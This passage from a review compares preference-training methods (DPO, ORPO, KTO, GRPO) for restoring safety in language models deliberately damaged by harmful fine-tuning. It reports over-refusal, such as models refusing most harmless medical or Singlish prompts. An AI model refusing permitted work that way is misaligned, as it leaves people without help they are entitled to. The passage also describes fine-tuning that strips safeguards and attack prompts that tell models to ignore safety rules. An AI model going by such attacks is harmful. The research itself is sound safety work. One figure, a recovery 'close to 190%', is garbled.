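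A stronger preference for harmful answers would be a particular problem for DPO with the damaged model as its reference, because the updates weaken as training proceeds. If harmful answers started out much more likely than refusals, training could end while they were still more likely.

The results with hh-rlhf, which has about half as many pairs, are consistent with this. DPO still cut the AdaLoRA-damaged model's ASR by 69 points, but it cut the ORPO-damaged model's by only 11, from 76% to 65%. ORPO's damage may have been moderately deep, so that DPO could undo it with the longer training but not with the shorter. The explanation remains a conjecture because Zhang and colleagues do not report the likelihoods needed to test it. They also did not try DPO with the original model as the reference, which might have avoided the problem.

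*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different repair. The study fine-tuned the same Llama model separately on three harmful datasets, then applied OneShot, a brief round of safety fine-tuning. OneShot raised the share of test questions answered safely from 18% to 100% after training on 100 harmful examples, from 10% to 67% after 500, and from 11% to 13% after 1,000. The repair was less effective when there were more harmful examples, although the datasets also differed in content. *TRACE* did not test DPO, ORPO or KTO, so it can't confirm or contradict the ranking of objectives.

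### An ASR of zero

Where DPO worked, it lowered Llama's ASR far below the original 35%. After AdaLoRA or ORPO damage, the recovered share was close to 190%. Going this far past the original behaviour could be an improvement, a sign of over-refusal, or both.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. One of their four sources, XSTest, is a test suite for this behaviour, but they used only harmful questions in their test. Their 1,900 questions include 255 about legal, financial or health matters, where useful information and harmful advice can be hard to tell apart. A model that gives no unsafe answers to these may well refuse some ordinary questions on the same subjects.

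The judges decide only whether an answer is unsafe, so a broken model that produces gibberish could also have a low ASR. A complete breakdown is unlikely, because the AdaLoRA-damaged model still averaged about 68 on the benchmarks after DPO, compared with 76 for the original Llama. Guo and colleagues also obtained an ASR of 0% on a different set of harmful prompts when they trained a base model with DPO on safety data, so the result is not unique to one test. It would still help to have people read some of the repaired models' answers, because Zhang and colleagues checked their judges against human labels only on 100 answers from original models and 100 from damaged ones.

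### When repair did the damage

The results for Gemma 2 were different, partly because most of the harmful fine-tuning did little damage to its safety. Its original ASR was 2%. ORPO raised it to 80% and DPO to 23%, while the four forms of SFT left it between 2% and 11%.

On the ORPO-damaged Gemma, the only one with severe damage, no repair brought the model close to its original state. With safe-rlhf, DPO lowered the ASR to 41%, recovering about half of the lost safety. LoRA and ORPO did almost as well at 44%, followed by QLoRA at 49%, while AdaLoRA and IA3 left the ASR above 70%. With hh-rlhf, ORPO did best at 47%, followed by DPO at 53% and LoRA at 60%.

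Several repairs made the five other Gemma models much less safe. ORPO with safe-rlhf raised the ASR of the IA3-damaged model, which was as safe as the original, from 2% to 42%. LoRA raised the ASRs of these models by 9 to 25 points and QLoRA by 16 to 27. DPO was the safest choice for these models, changing none of their ASRs by more than 3 points. A host should measure a model's ASR before trying to repair it, because some repairs can undo good safety training.

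After ORPO repair with safe-rlhf, ASRs were between 37% and 44% for both models and all six kinds of damage, though they had ranged from 2% to 80% before. ORPO raised the low ASRs and lowered the high ones, which suggests that the final level came from the data.

The preferred answers in safe-rlhf may explain this, since they only had to be more benign than the rejected ones and some may themselves be harmful. A model that imitates them would learn to answer some harmful questions, however safe it was at the start. DPO isn't limited to the safety level of the preferred answers, because its loss rewards a larger gap between the two answers and can push the model beyond the better one. Zhang and colleagues don't report running the three judges on the preferred answers, which would be a simple test of this explanation. They did find that models repaired with the same dataset had similar patterns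 of harm across categories, which they also attribute to the data.

### The choice of dataset

The next table compares the two datasets' average effects on Llama across all six kinds of damage. Changes in ASR are in percentage points, and "benchmarks" means the change in the average of the four general benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Repair | ASR, safe-rlhf | Benchmarks, safe-rlhf | ASR, hh-rlhf | Benchmarks, hh-rlhf |
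|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −21.7 | −2.5 | −10.2 | −14.3 |
| QLoRA | −20.0 | −1.9 | −5.7 | −6.8 |
| AdaLoRA | −20.7 | 0.0 | −6.5 | −3.6 |
| IA3 | −15.3 | 0.0 | −3.7 | −2.3 |
| ORPO | −25.0 | −5.5 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| DPO | −39.8 | −7.9 | −25.3 | −5.9 |

Every method restored less safety with hh-rlhf. ORPO changed the most, from the second-best repair to one that made Llama more harmful on average. It raised the ASR after five of the six kinds of damage, by as much as 20 points. DPO still had the best average, but only because of its results on the models damaged by AdaLoRA, IA3 and DPO. LoRA was a better repair than DPO after LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO damage. The paper's text mentions only the first two of these exceptions, but its detailed results also show the third.

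Zhang and colleagues attribute the better results with safe-rlhf to its broader coverage of harms and its larger size, but the experiment can't separate these causes. Five passes over 950 pairs is also nearly twice as much training as five passes over 500, and the quality of the preferred answers may differ. Using equal numbers of pairs from the two collections for repair would remove the difference in size.

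The effect of a safety dataset also varies between models that have not been deliberately damaged. *Beyond SFT* (2025) studied safety training for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. SFT on one safety dataset produced a large safety gain in a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but raised the safety score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. *Beyond SFT* suggests that this is because the dataset was closer in style to the DeepSeek model's own output. A repair dataset that suits Llama might therefore suit another model poorly.

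### What the repairs cost

Zhang and colleagues call the loss of usefulness from DPO "slight" in their summary of findings and "notable" in their discussion of Llama. With safe-rlhf, DPO lowered Llama's benchmark average by 7.9 points, compared with 5.5 for ORPO and at most 2.5 for the forms of SFT. Much of the gap between DPO and ORPO came from the LoRA-damaged model, which lost 11.9 points with DPO and became no safer. On the other five models, the average loss was 7.1 points with DPO and 5.8 with ORPO. Gemma lost only about 1 point on average with DPO, compared with 3 with LoRA.

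With hh-rlhf, LoRA reduced Llama's benchmark performance more than any other repair method. In the worst case, it lowered the IA3-damaged model's benchmark average from 77.52 to 55.78 while reducing the ASR by only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benchmark drop to the model following instructions less well and therefore giving answers in the wrong format.

Their evidence for this comes from an earlier step, in which they damaged Llama with LoRA. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, fell from 85.2% to 66.1%. If the 21.62% of answers in the wrong format all counted as errors, its accuracy on the other answers was about 84% (66.1/78.4), so format errors can explain nearly the whole fall on BoolQ. BoolQ accounted for just over half of the fall in the average of the four benchmarks, and the rest came from tests for which the paper gives no count of format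 errors.

The larger fall, from 77.52 to 55.78, is harder to explain this way. An average drop of 21.74 points on four tests totals about 87 points, which is more than the model's entire BoolQ score of 85.5 before the repair. Format errors would therefore have to be common on at least two of the tests. This is possible, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many this model made, so some of the lost points may reflect lost ability. A format error can also cause problems for a customer whose software expects answers in a fixed form.

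Some evidence suggests that format problems are reversible. Repairing the LoRA-damaged Llama with AdaLoRA and safe-rlhf raised its benchmark average by 5.2 points, although the repair data contained no benchmark questions. The additional training seems more likely to have restored the model's ability to follow instructions than to have taught it new facts or mathematics.

Small differences in the benchmark averages mean little. The scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are all multiples of 1/64, which implies that Zhang and colleagues used only 64 questions. The full test set has 1,319, according to EvalScope, a software toolkit for testing models. With 64 questions, one more correct answer raises the four-test average by 0.4 points, and the random selection of GSM8K questions alone gives that average a standard error of about 1.4 points.

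DPO also took the most time to run, while ORPO took only slightly longer than SFT. DPO and ORPO both used less GPU memory than every form of SFT except QLoRA, which is surprising for DPO because it compares the model with a reference model. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO and ORPO with the AutoTrain library and SFT with another, using each library's default settings. Hugging Face's *AutoTrain documentation* lists 4-bit weights as the default, so the memory saving may come from the storage format rather than the objectives.

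### Does DPO generalize better?

Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to better generalization from varied safe answers, whereas SFT and ORPO rely on imitation, which captures mainly surface wording. They argue that imitation works well when the aim is to damage a model, because the preferred answers are clearly harmful and the rejected ones are stock refusals. This would explain why ORPO was the most effective method for causing damage.

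Zhang and colleagues support the account with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the tokens it would predict at that point. They applied it to the question "How do I best choke someone?" In the original Gemma, layers 27 to 42 produced words of refusal such as "sorry", and these remained after LoRA damage. After DPO damage, they gave way to hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". After ORPO damage, the later layers produced harmful words such as "strangle". This suggests that ORPO replaced Gemma's refusals while DPO only weakened them, though the evidence comes from a single question. They did not apply the technique to repaired models, so it provides no direct evidence of how DPO restores safety.

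This account explains why DPO could bring Llama's ASR to zero while ORPO and SFT stopped at around 40%, but not why DPO failed after LoRA and QLoRA damage. The repair data were the same each time, so an explanation based on them should apply regardless of which method caused the damage.

The hh-rlhf results are also hard to reconcile with this account. It implies that ORPO and SFT should perform similarly, since both imitate the preferred answers, but LoRA restored more safety than ORPO after all six kinds of damage to Llama. The software may again be the cause, because Hugging Face limits prompts to 128 tokens by default and many hh-rlhf prompts are conversations with several turns. If Zhang and colleagues kept that limit, ORPO and DPO may have trained on truncated prompts.

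Research on the internal effects of preference training does not support a sharp contrast between DPO and ORPO either. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference algorithms on three model architectures, using models that had not been deliberately damaged. It tested, among other things, how easily a simple classifier could detect preferences from a model's internal signals. DPO and ORPO often made this harder, and the paper describes similar distortions under both, whereas KTO tended to make it easier. DPO and ORPO may still differ in how well they generalize, but this study gives no reason to expect that.

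A simpler explanation is that ORPO and SFT reproduced the mixture of safe and harmful answers in the data, while DPO moved away from the worse answer in each pair. That would account for ORPO's convergence on about 40% and DPO's much lower ASRs without assuming that imitation teaches only wording. If so, ORPO and SFT should do better with data in which every preferred answer is a refusal. A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with repeated rounds of damage and repair, offers some support. ORPO restored the most safety when the repair data were the original 390 questions with refusals as the preferred answers. But those questions had also been used to cause the damage, which may have made the repair easier.

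### Limits of the comparison

The training settings make it hard to draw a clear conclusion about DPO versus SFT. SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times that of DPO and ORPO, and Zhang and colleagues did not report trying others. DPO's rate of 0.00003 was high compared with other safety work. Guo and colleagues used 0.000001 and two passes, and *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) used 0.0000005 for several variants of DPO. These figures are only a rough guide, because LoRA usually needs higher rates than full fine-tuning. Still, the high rate and five passes could have contributed both to DPO's very low ASRs and to its loss of usefulness. A lower rate or fewer passes might have preserved more of Llama's ability but restored less of its safety.

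The comparison between DPO and ORPO is fairer because both used the same learning rate, software and data. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report β or λ. AutoTrain's default β is 0.1. If ORPO's λ was also low, a higher value might have given different results.

Each combination also has only one reported result, with no measure of how much it would vary if training were repeated. Random selection of the 1,900 test questions gives each ASR a standard error of about 1 point, but variation between training runs could be larger. Differences of a few points, such as those between LoRA and ORPO on Llama with safe-rlhf, are therefore weak evidence. Gaps of about 40 points are much harder to attribute to chance, especially since, with both datasets, DPO had large successes on three of the damaged Llama models and failed after LoRA and QLoRA damage.

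We can conclude with some confidence that DPO can suppress harmful answers in a damaged Llama far more than imitating the same preferred answers does, and that it sometimes fails entirely with these settings. The dataset also clearly has a strong effect, and there is a clear risk of harming a model that was still safe. The evidence for a general ranking of the objectives is much weaker. The study repaired only two models, both released in 2024 with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and DPO had a large advantage on only one of them. All of the damage in the repair experiment came from small additions to the weights, so we also don't know how the objectives would compare after full fine-tuning.

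The study left out reinforcement learning because it requires a lot of computing and human feedback is difficult to collect. It also did not test KTO, so evidence on whether KTO can restore safety has to come from other kinds of experiments.

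## What is known about KTO and the other objectives?

No published study appears to have used KTO, reinforcement learning, SimPO or IPO to repair a deliberately damaged model. The evidence on these objectives is indirect and comes from models that had little safety training to begin with or had been adapted for a harmless purpose. In those experiments, KTO and DPO both greatly reduce harmful answers, and which does better depends on the model and the data.

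Research on repair has mostly tried techniques other than preference objectives. For example, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, damaged three chat models and compared five repairs, including restoring some of the original weights and correcting the model's internal signals. None of the five used a preference objective. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) calls safety recovery "a critical but underexplored area".

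### The closest case

*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda et al., 2025) applied KTO and then DPO to Meditron-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on medical texts. Meditron initially scored 0.57 for safety, compared with 0.63 for Llama 3.1, so the medical training may have slightly weakened its safety. After one cycle of KTO and DPO, its score was 0.81.

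Most of this gain came from refusing nearly everything. The share of harmless questions that Meditron refused or answered only with caution rose from 17% to 79%. The safety score gives credit for answering harmless questions, but only about a quarter of the prompts are harmless, so a model that refused every prompt would score about 0.75. Llama 3.1's score rose less, from 0.63 to 0.71. Because DPO came after KTO, Meditron's final score doesn't show how much each method contributed.

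### KTO and DPO in Singlish

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, KTO and DPO more directly in *Safe at the Margins*. They tried to stop SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, from producing toxic text in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. SEA-Lion had no explicit safety training. They put posts from Singaporean online forums into prompts, such as a request to continue the conversation. For each toxic post, GPT-4o wrote a refusal, which they paired with SEA-Lion's original reply. Each harmless post had only SEA-Lion's original reply, labelled desirable.

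KTO could use all of these data, while DPO used only the toxic prompts because the harmless ones had no preference pairs. Lim and colleagues then tested each model on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
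| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by KTO is better than DPO. The last row suggests that this advantage came from the training data. When KTO trained on toxic prompts alone, as DPO did, it caused slightly more over-refusal than DPO. DPO could probably have benefited from the harmless prompts too if each had come with a pair of replies, such as SEA-Lion's helpful reply and a needless refusal.

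SFT alone produced most of the improvement, probably because its target answers were refusals written for the purpose. Adding KTO raised the refusal rate by only about one percentage point. The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, which is an 83% reduction. The higher figure seems to come from the refusal rate.

Small differences in the toxicity rate also mean little. After SFT and KTO, the model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, yet the toxicity detector flagged 8.7% of its replies. At least 8.3% of the replies were therefore counted as both refusals and toxic text, perhaps because some refusals repeated offensive words. The model trained with KTO alone had a lower toxicity rate, but this may only be because it refused less often.

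### KTO's unstable training

During KTO training without SFT, the model's KL divergence from the reference model jumped, while the rewards on unsafe examples declined. Lim and colleagues suspect the jump made training focus on desirable answers and neglect undesirable ones. KTO's formula predicts this effect when its reference point z0 rises.

Running SFT before KTO prevented the jump. It may do the same for a damaged model, since SFT on refusals would bring the model closer to the desired behaviour before KTO starts. But in this experiment SFT, not KTO, made SEA-Lion worse at following instructions. Its score on a test of this ability fell from 78.7 to 71.9 after SFT alone and to 71.5 after SFT and KTO, while KTO alone raised it to 79.9. Lim and colleagues report no such scores for DPO.

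The learning rate may also explain why KTO alone produced fewer refusals. Lim and colleagues used 0.0000005 for both KTO and DPO, a tenth of the starting rate that KTO's developers recommend. Their rate for SFT was 40 times the one they used for KTO and DPO. KTO alone may not have trained long enough at such a low rate.

They also propose a variant called KTO-S, which changes how the reference point enters the loss. KTO's gradient weight depends on s(y) − z0, where s(y) is the answer's shift from the reference model. KTO-S replaces this with

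s(y) + sign(s(y)) · z0

The sign is +1 if an answer is more likely than under the reference model and −1 if it is less likely. As the whole model drifts away from the reference, an answer that has already become more likely can gain weight under KTO but loses weight under KTO-S.

KTO and KTO-S use the same formula for answers that have become less likely. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that z0 is 10, the refusal's shift is +10 and the harmful answer's is −20. With β = 0.1, KTO-S lowers the refusal's weight from 0.25 to 0.10 but leaves the harmful answer's at 0.05, so it promotes the refusal less strongly without suppressing the harmful answer any more strongly.

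In the experiment, KTO-S made the divergence fluctuate less and the loss fall faster, but the model was no safer than with ordinary KTO. Without SFT, the KTO-S model refused 75.2% of toxic prompts, compared with 76.5% for KTO. With SFT first, it refused 99.5% of toxic prompts and 4.1% of harmless ones, compared with 99.6% and 1.0% for KTO. KTO-S might help if a repair becomes unstable, but there is no evidence that it restores more safety than KTO.

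### Many losses on Falcon

An older paper, *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025), compares more objectives. It uses eleven losses to train Falcon 11B, a 2024 model, on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which appears to be the collection Zhang and colleagues call safe-rlhf.

Before this training, Falcon gave safe answers to 64.4% of plain harmful prompts. KTO raised this to 98.7%, DPO to 99.3% and IPO to 99.9%, but ORPO only to 66.4%. On prompts with added attacks, such as misleading prefixes or instructions to ignore safety rules, Falcon's ASR was initially 45.6%. DPO and KTO cut it to about 1% and IPO to 0.07%, while ORPO left it at 33.1%. ORPO's weak results fit the earlier explanation that it imitates the preferred answers, which are safer than the rejected ones but not necessarily safe.

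Alami and colleagues chose noise contrastive alignment (NCA) as the best balance between safety and general ability. NCA adds a penalty when either the preferred or the rejected answer becomes more likely than under the reference model. The resulting model gave safe answers to 98.0% of plain harmful prompts and averaged 30.2 on six general benchmarks, compared with 29.8 for the original model. Their results support robust DPO, a variant that allows for some wrong labels, equally well. It gave 99.9% safe answers and averaged 29.9 on the benchmarks. IPO had the lowest average, at 27.4, mainly because the model became worse at following instructions.

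The paper also reports a loss of mathematical ability, but Falcon scored only 1.2% on the mathematics test before safety training, so it had little ability to lose. It scored 0.4% after DPO, 0.1% after KTO and 1.5% after NCA. The paper doesn't test for over-refusal, which is a bigger problem because several models gave safe answers to nearly 100% of the prompts.

### A reversal between two models

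The student workshop paper *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), from the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared DPO, ORPO and KTO with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Many developers use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for RLHF. Each method started with a model already trained to follow general instructions and trained it further on a mixture of general and safety preferences.

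On LLaMA-7B, DPO and PPO were the safest methods. The starting model gave harmful answers to 58% of prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset outside the training data. This fell to 11% after DPO, 18% after PPO, 29% after KTO and 42% after ORPO. On a second dataset outside the training data, the rate was 2% after either DPO or PPO, 34% after KTO and 46% after ORPO.

On Qwen2, KTO was much safer than DPO. KTO's rates on the same two tests were 17% and 16%, while DPO's were 42% on both and ORPO's were 48% and 60%. The reason for the reversal is unclear. Janiak and colleagues used the same learning rate for DPO and KTO but different values of β, and these settings may have suited the two models differently. They did not test PPO on Qwen2, so their conclusion that PPO and DPO lead in safety rests on one old model.

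Models trained with any of the methods rarely refused harmless prompts, but these prompts were ordinary instructions and didn't include harmless questions that sound dangerous. Training with DPO or KTO produced the most accurate answers to unfamiliar instructions but also tended to make answers longer. On one test, a judge rated 49% of LLaMA's answers as at least as concise as the reference answers before DPO, and 26% after.

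### Variants of DPO on tool requests

*MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) tested whether changing DPO's loss could improve refusals of harmful tool requests. These requests avoid suspicious wording but ask a model to use file tools for an attack, such as stealing credentials. Halloran trained Llama 3.2 1B with ten losses, including standard DPO, robust DPO and NCA. The model answered each test request ten times, and a request counted as refused only if all ten answers were refusals.

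Standard DPO had the highest strict refusal rate, 23.9%, on average about twice that of the other variants. Models trained with it still accepted nearly all harmless tool requests. The test did not include KTO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO. It used only 115 attacks, so the exact ranking of the variants is uncertain, but its results do not support preferring robust DPO or NCA because of the Falcon results.

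Halloran also extended the training of a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 from 15 passes over the data to 90. The loss had levelled off within the first 15 passes, and the extra training barely improved the model's refusals, so a low training loss is not good evidence that a repair has worked.

### Reinforcement learning needs some refusals

Reinforcement learning could have a particular problem with badly damaged models, because it learns from answers that the model generates itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, examined the problem in GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer the advantage

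A = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in the group is unsafe and receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing about safety.

If the model has a probability p of answering a prompt safely, the probability that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

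1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model answers a prompt safely 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of including at least one safe answer. If it does so only 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. Harmful fine-tuning could easily reduce the rate of safe answers to that level for some prompts. In a preliminary experiment on models that had not been deliberately damaged, Chen and colleagues found that all eight answers were already unsafe in half of the groups. Rewards with more than two levels would help only partly, since GRPO would then promote the least harmful answer in a group where all eight are harmful.

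The effect of ordinary GRPO varied widely between models. In an 8B model derived from DeepSeek-R1, it reduced the average rate of harmful answers across three tests from 52% to 13%, but raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6%. In Qwen3-4B, the average rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 30% to 33%. Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, also trains the model to imitate safe reference answers and makes other changes, such as using separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. Beacon reduced harmful answers to 8% in the 8B model and 2% in Qwen3-4B, with over-refusal of about 1% or less in both.

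*CHASE* (2026) combines the methods in a different order. It uses GRPO first, collects the model's occasional refusals, and trains on them with SFT alongside an equal number of harmless examples. This works only if the model still refuses sometimes. For a badly damaged model, it seems more sensible to start with SFT on refusals written by people or another model, and use reinforcement learning only after the model has begun to refuse.

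### Where the rankings agree

The table summarizes the six studies. None of them started with a deliberately damaged model.

| Study | Starting model | Training data | Safety result | Usefulness result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nghiem and colleagues | Meditron-8B, adapted to medicine | Answers to medical prompts, labelled by a judge | Safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 with KTO, then DPO | Wrongful refusals or cautions rose from 17% to 79% |
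| Lim and colleagues | SEA-Lion 8B | 25,000 Singlish examples | Toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7% with SFT and KTO, and to 8.1% with SFT and DPO | Refusals of harmless prompts were 1.0% with KTO and 24.0% with DPO |
| Alami and colleagues | Falcon 11B | 47,077 safety pairs | Safe answers rose from 64% to 99% with DPO or KTO, and to 66% with ORPO | Benchmark average fell from 29.8 to about 29.3 with DPO or KTO |
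| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA-7B and Qwen2 | About 20,500 general and safety examples | DPO and PPO were safest on LLaMA, KTO on Qwen2 | DPO and KTO were the most accurate but often wordy |
| Halloran | Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful and harmless tool requests | Standard DPO was the best of ten losses, at 23.9% strict refusal | DPO-trained models accepted nearly all harmless requests |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models | Harmful and harmless prompts | GRPO helped one model greatly and made another slightly worse | Over-refusal reached 25.6% in one model |

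ORPO was the least safe of the preference methods in both studies that included it. DPO was consistently effective at reducing harmful answers, though it sometimes caused heavy over-refusal. How KTO compares with DPO is less clear, since the two were nearly equal on Falcon and their ranking reversed between LLaMA and Qwen2.

One result suggests that these rankings do not carry over to damaged models. On the seriously damaged Llama models that Zhang and colleagues repaired with safe-rlhf, ORPO did nearly as well as DPO on average, and DPO's success depended on the kind of damage. None of the studies in the table varied the kind of damage, so they could not have shown this dependence.

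The reference model is one likely reason for the difference. Falcon and SEA-Lion answered many harmful requests, but no one had deliberately trained them to prefer harmful answers. A damaged model may start with a much stronger preference for them. If that model is also the reference, this preference could limit DPO more than KTO. But a damaged model may also still have internal signals about harmful requests that Falcon and SEA-Lion never learned, which would make any repair easier.

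### When unpaired labels help

KTO's clearest practical advantage is that it doesn't need paired answers to the same prompt. A provider with logs of harmful answers that users reported, but no safe answers to the same prompts, can label the logged answers undesirable and add refusals from another collection as desirable examples. The refusals are needed because, as with NPO, harmful answers alone would not teach the model what to say instead.

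The two collections can differ in size. With 900 harmful answers and 100 refusals, giving each refusal nine times the weight of a harmful answer would make their total weights equal. The provider should also include helpful answers to harmless requests, because Lim and colleagues found that leaving them out raised over-refusal from 1.0% to 30.6%.

Making pairs can take a lot of work. Nghiem and colleagues had one answer to each prompt, so for DPO they generated a second answer with the opposite label and checked it with a judge. They discarded pairs that failed the check, which typically left DPO with a fraction of the original data. KTO could use every judged answer. This difference matters most when a good answer needs care, such as when a medical question calls for cautious advice rather than a flat refusal.

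The advantage is smaller for plainly harmful requests. Halloran used a fixed refusal message as the preferred answer to every attack, which takes almost no effort to write. A provider that still has the original safe model could also run it on the logged prompts and pair its refusals with the harmful answers. In that case, the choice between KTO and DPO should depend on how well each repairs the model, which the provider would have to test.

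## Why can preference training lower refusals instead of raising them?

Preference training can lower refusals through likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely even as the training loss falls. Probability shifts to other answers, which may be harmful. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

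Displacement is often harmless. If a refusal loses probability to a differently worded refusal, the model is as safe as before. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement, and they call displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers.

### From "No" to "Yes"

The simplest demonstration uses one-word answers to a single prompt, which asks whether the model would say a given statement. In slides for a talk on the paper, Razin (2025) gives the example "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals". The preferred answer is "No" and the rejected answer is "Never". During DPO training of OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell on average from a high of 0.85 to a low of 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40.

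The cause lies in how a model chooses a token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and has a vector W for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of W and h, and tokens with higher scores are more likely. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves h in the direction

W_No − W_Never

This subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. The remaining direction reflects how they differ, and training raises the score of any token whose vector points that way.

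As an example with invented numbers, suppose the vectors have two coordinates and the first roughly represents disagreement. The hidden state starts at (1, 0.5), and W_No − W_Never is (−0.5, 2). Adding half of that difference moves the hidden state to (0.75, 1.5).

| Token | Vector | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 57% | 3.0 | 31% |
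| Never | (2.5, −1) | 2.0 | 35% | 0.375 | 2% |
| Yes | (−1, 3) | 0.5 | 8% | 3.75 | 66% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 0.5 to 2.625, so DPO's loss has fallen, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

Razin and colleagues found similar geometry in real models. In Gemma-2B, the part of W_No − W_Never that pointed along the vector for "No" had a length of 0.16, while the part at right angles to it had a length of 3.14. The example leaves out that training also changes the vectors for "No" and "Never". That change favours "No", and Razin and colleagues prove that the probability of "No" could not fall in this setting if the hidden state stayed fixed.

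The rise of "Yes" did not last. By step 25, most of the probability in OLMo-1B had moved to " no", in lower case with a leading space. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell by 0.21 at one stage, but after 100 steps it was higher than at the start in all ten runs. Catastrophic displacement can therefore reverse with longer training, though a short repair could end before it does.

### Refusals paired with refusals

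Razin and colleagues took 435 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and used 85% of them for training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, neither of which had been deliberately made unsafe, each generated two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one. One pass of DPO over these pairs, about a dozen updates, cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's by even more. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts.

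Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. In one of Llama's pairs, the prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both answers declined and offered to help with something else, in almost the same words, but after DPO Llama wrote the email. As in the "No" and "Never" example, the training signal came from small differences between two answers that should both have been acceptable.

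Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop happens because the two answers in a pair are similar, whether or not they are safe.

The learning rate may have increased the effect. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and chose the highest one that still reduced the loss. A lower rate might have done less damage, but it would not have removed the cause. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, also lowered refusals.

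### Filtering the pairs

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let a_w be the average of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and a_l the same average for the rejected answer. The version they used for filtering is

CHES = a_w · a_l − a_w · a_w

The score is zero if the two averages are identical and typically negative if the answers are very different, so higher scores mean more similar answers. It comes from a formula for how fast the preferred answer's likelihood changes, with all the coefficients set to one. This is a rough simplification, since only about 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models tested. Still, the score predicted losses well on general preference data. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, those trained on higher-scoring groups always lost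 more likelihood on the preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

The original score sums hidden states instead of averaging them, so it is higher when the rejected answer is longer. Realignment pairs often combine a short refusal with a long harmful answer, so a filter that removes high-scoring pairs could discard the most useful ones.

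Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. They compared this with two other remedies. One added an SFT term on the preferred answers to DPO's loss. The other replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs, each containing a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled non-refusal. The table gives the average change in the log-likelihood of the preferred answers.

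| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Of the remedies, filtering raised refusals the most, even though the preferred answers still became less likely. The probability they lost presumably moved to other refusals, which would make the drop harmless. The refusal rates after each remedy appear in a chart, without exact figures.

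The filter has to be strict. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more. The filtered run also involved much less training, and they report no run on 18 randomly chosen pairs, so selecting pairs by score may not explain all of the improvement. The gold run is harder to compare with the others because it used a fifth of their learning rate.

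### What later work adds

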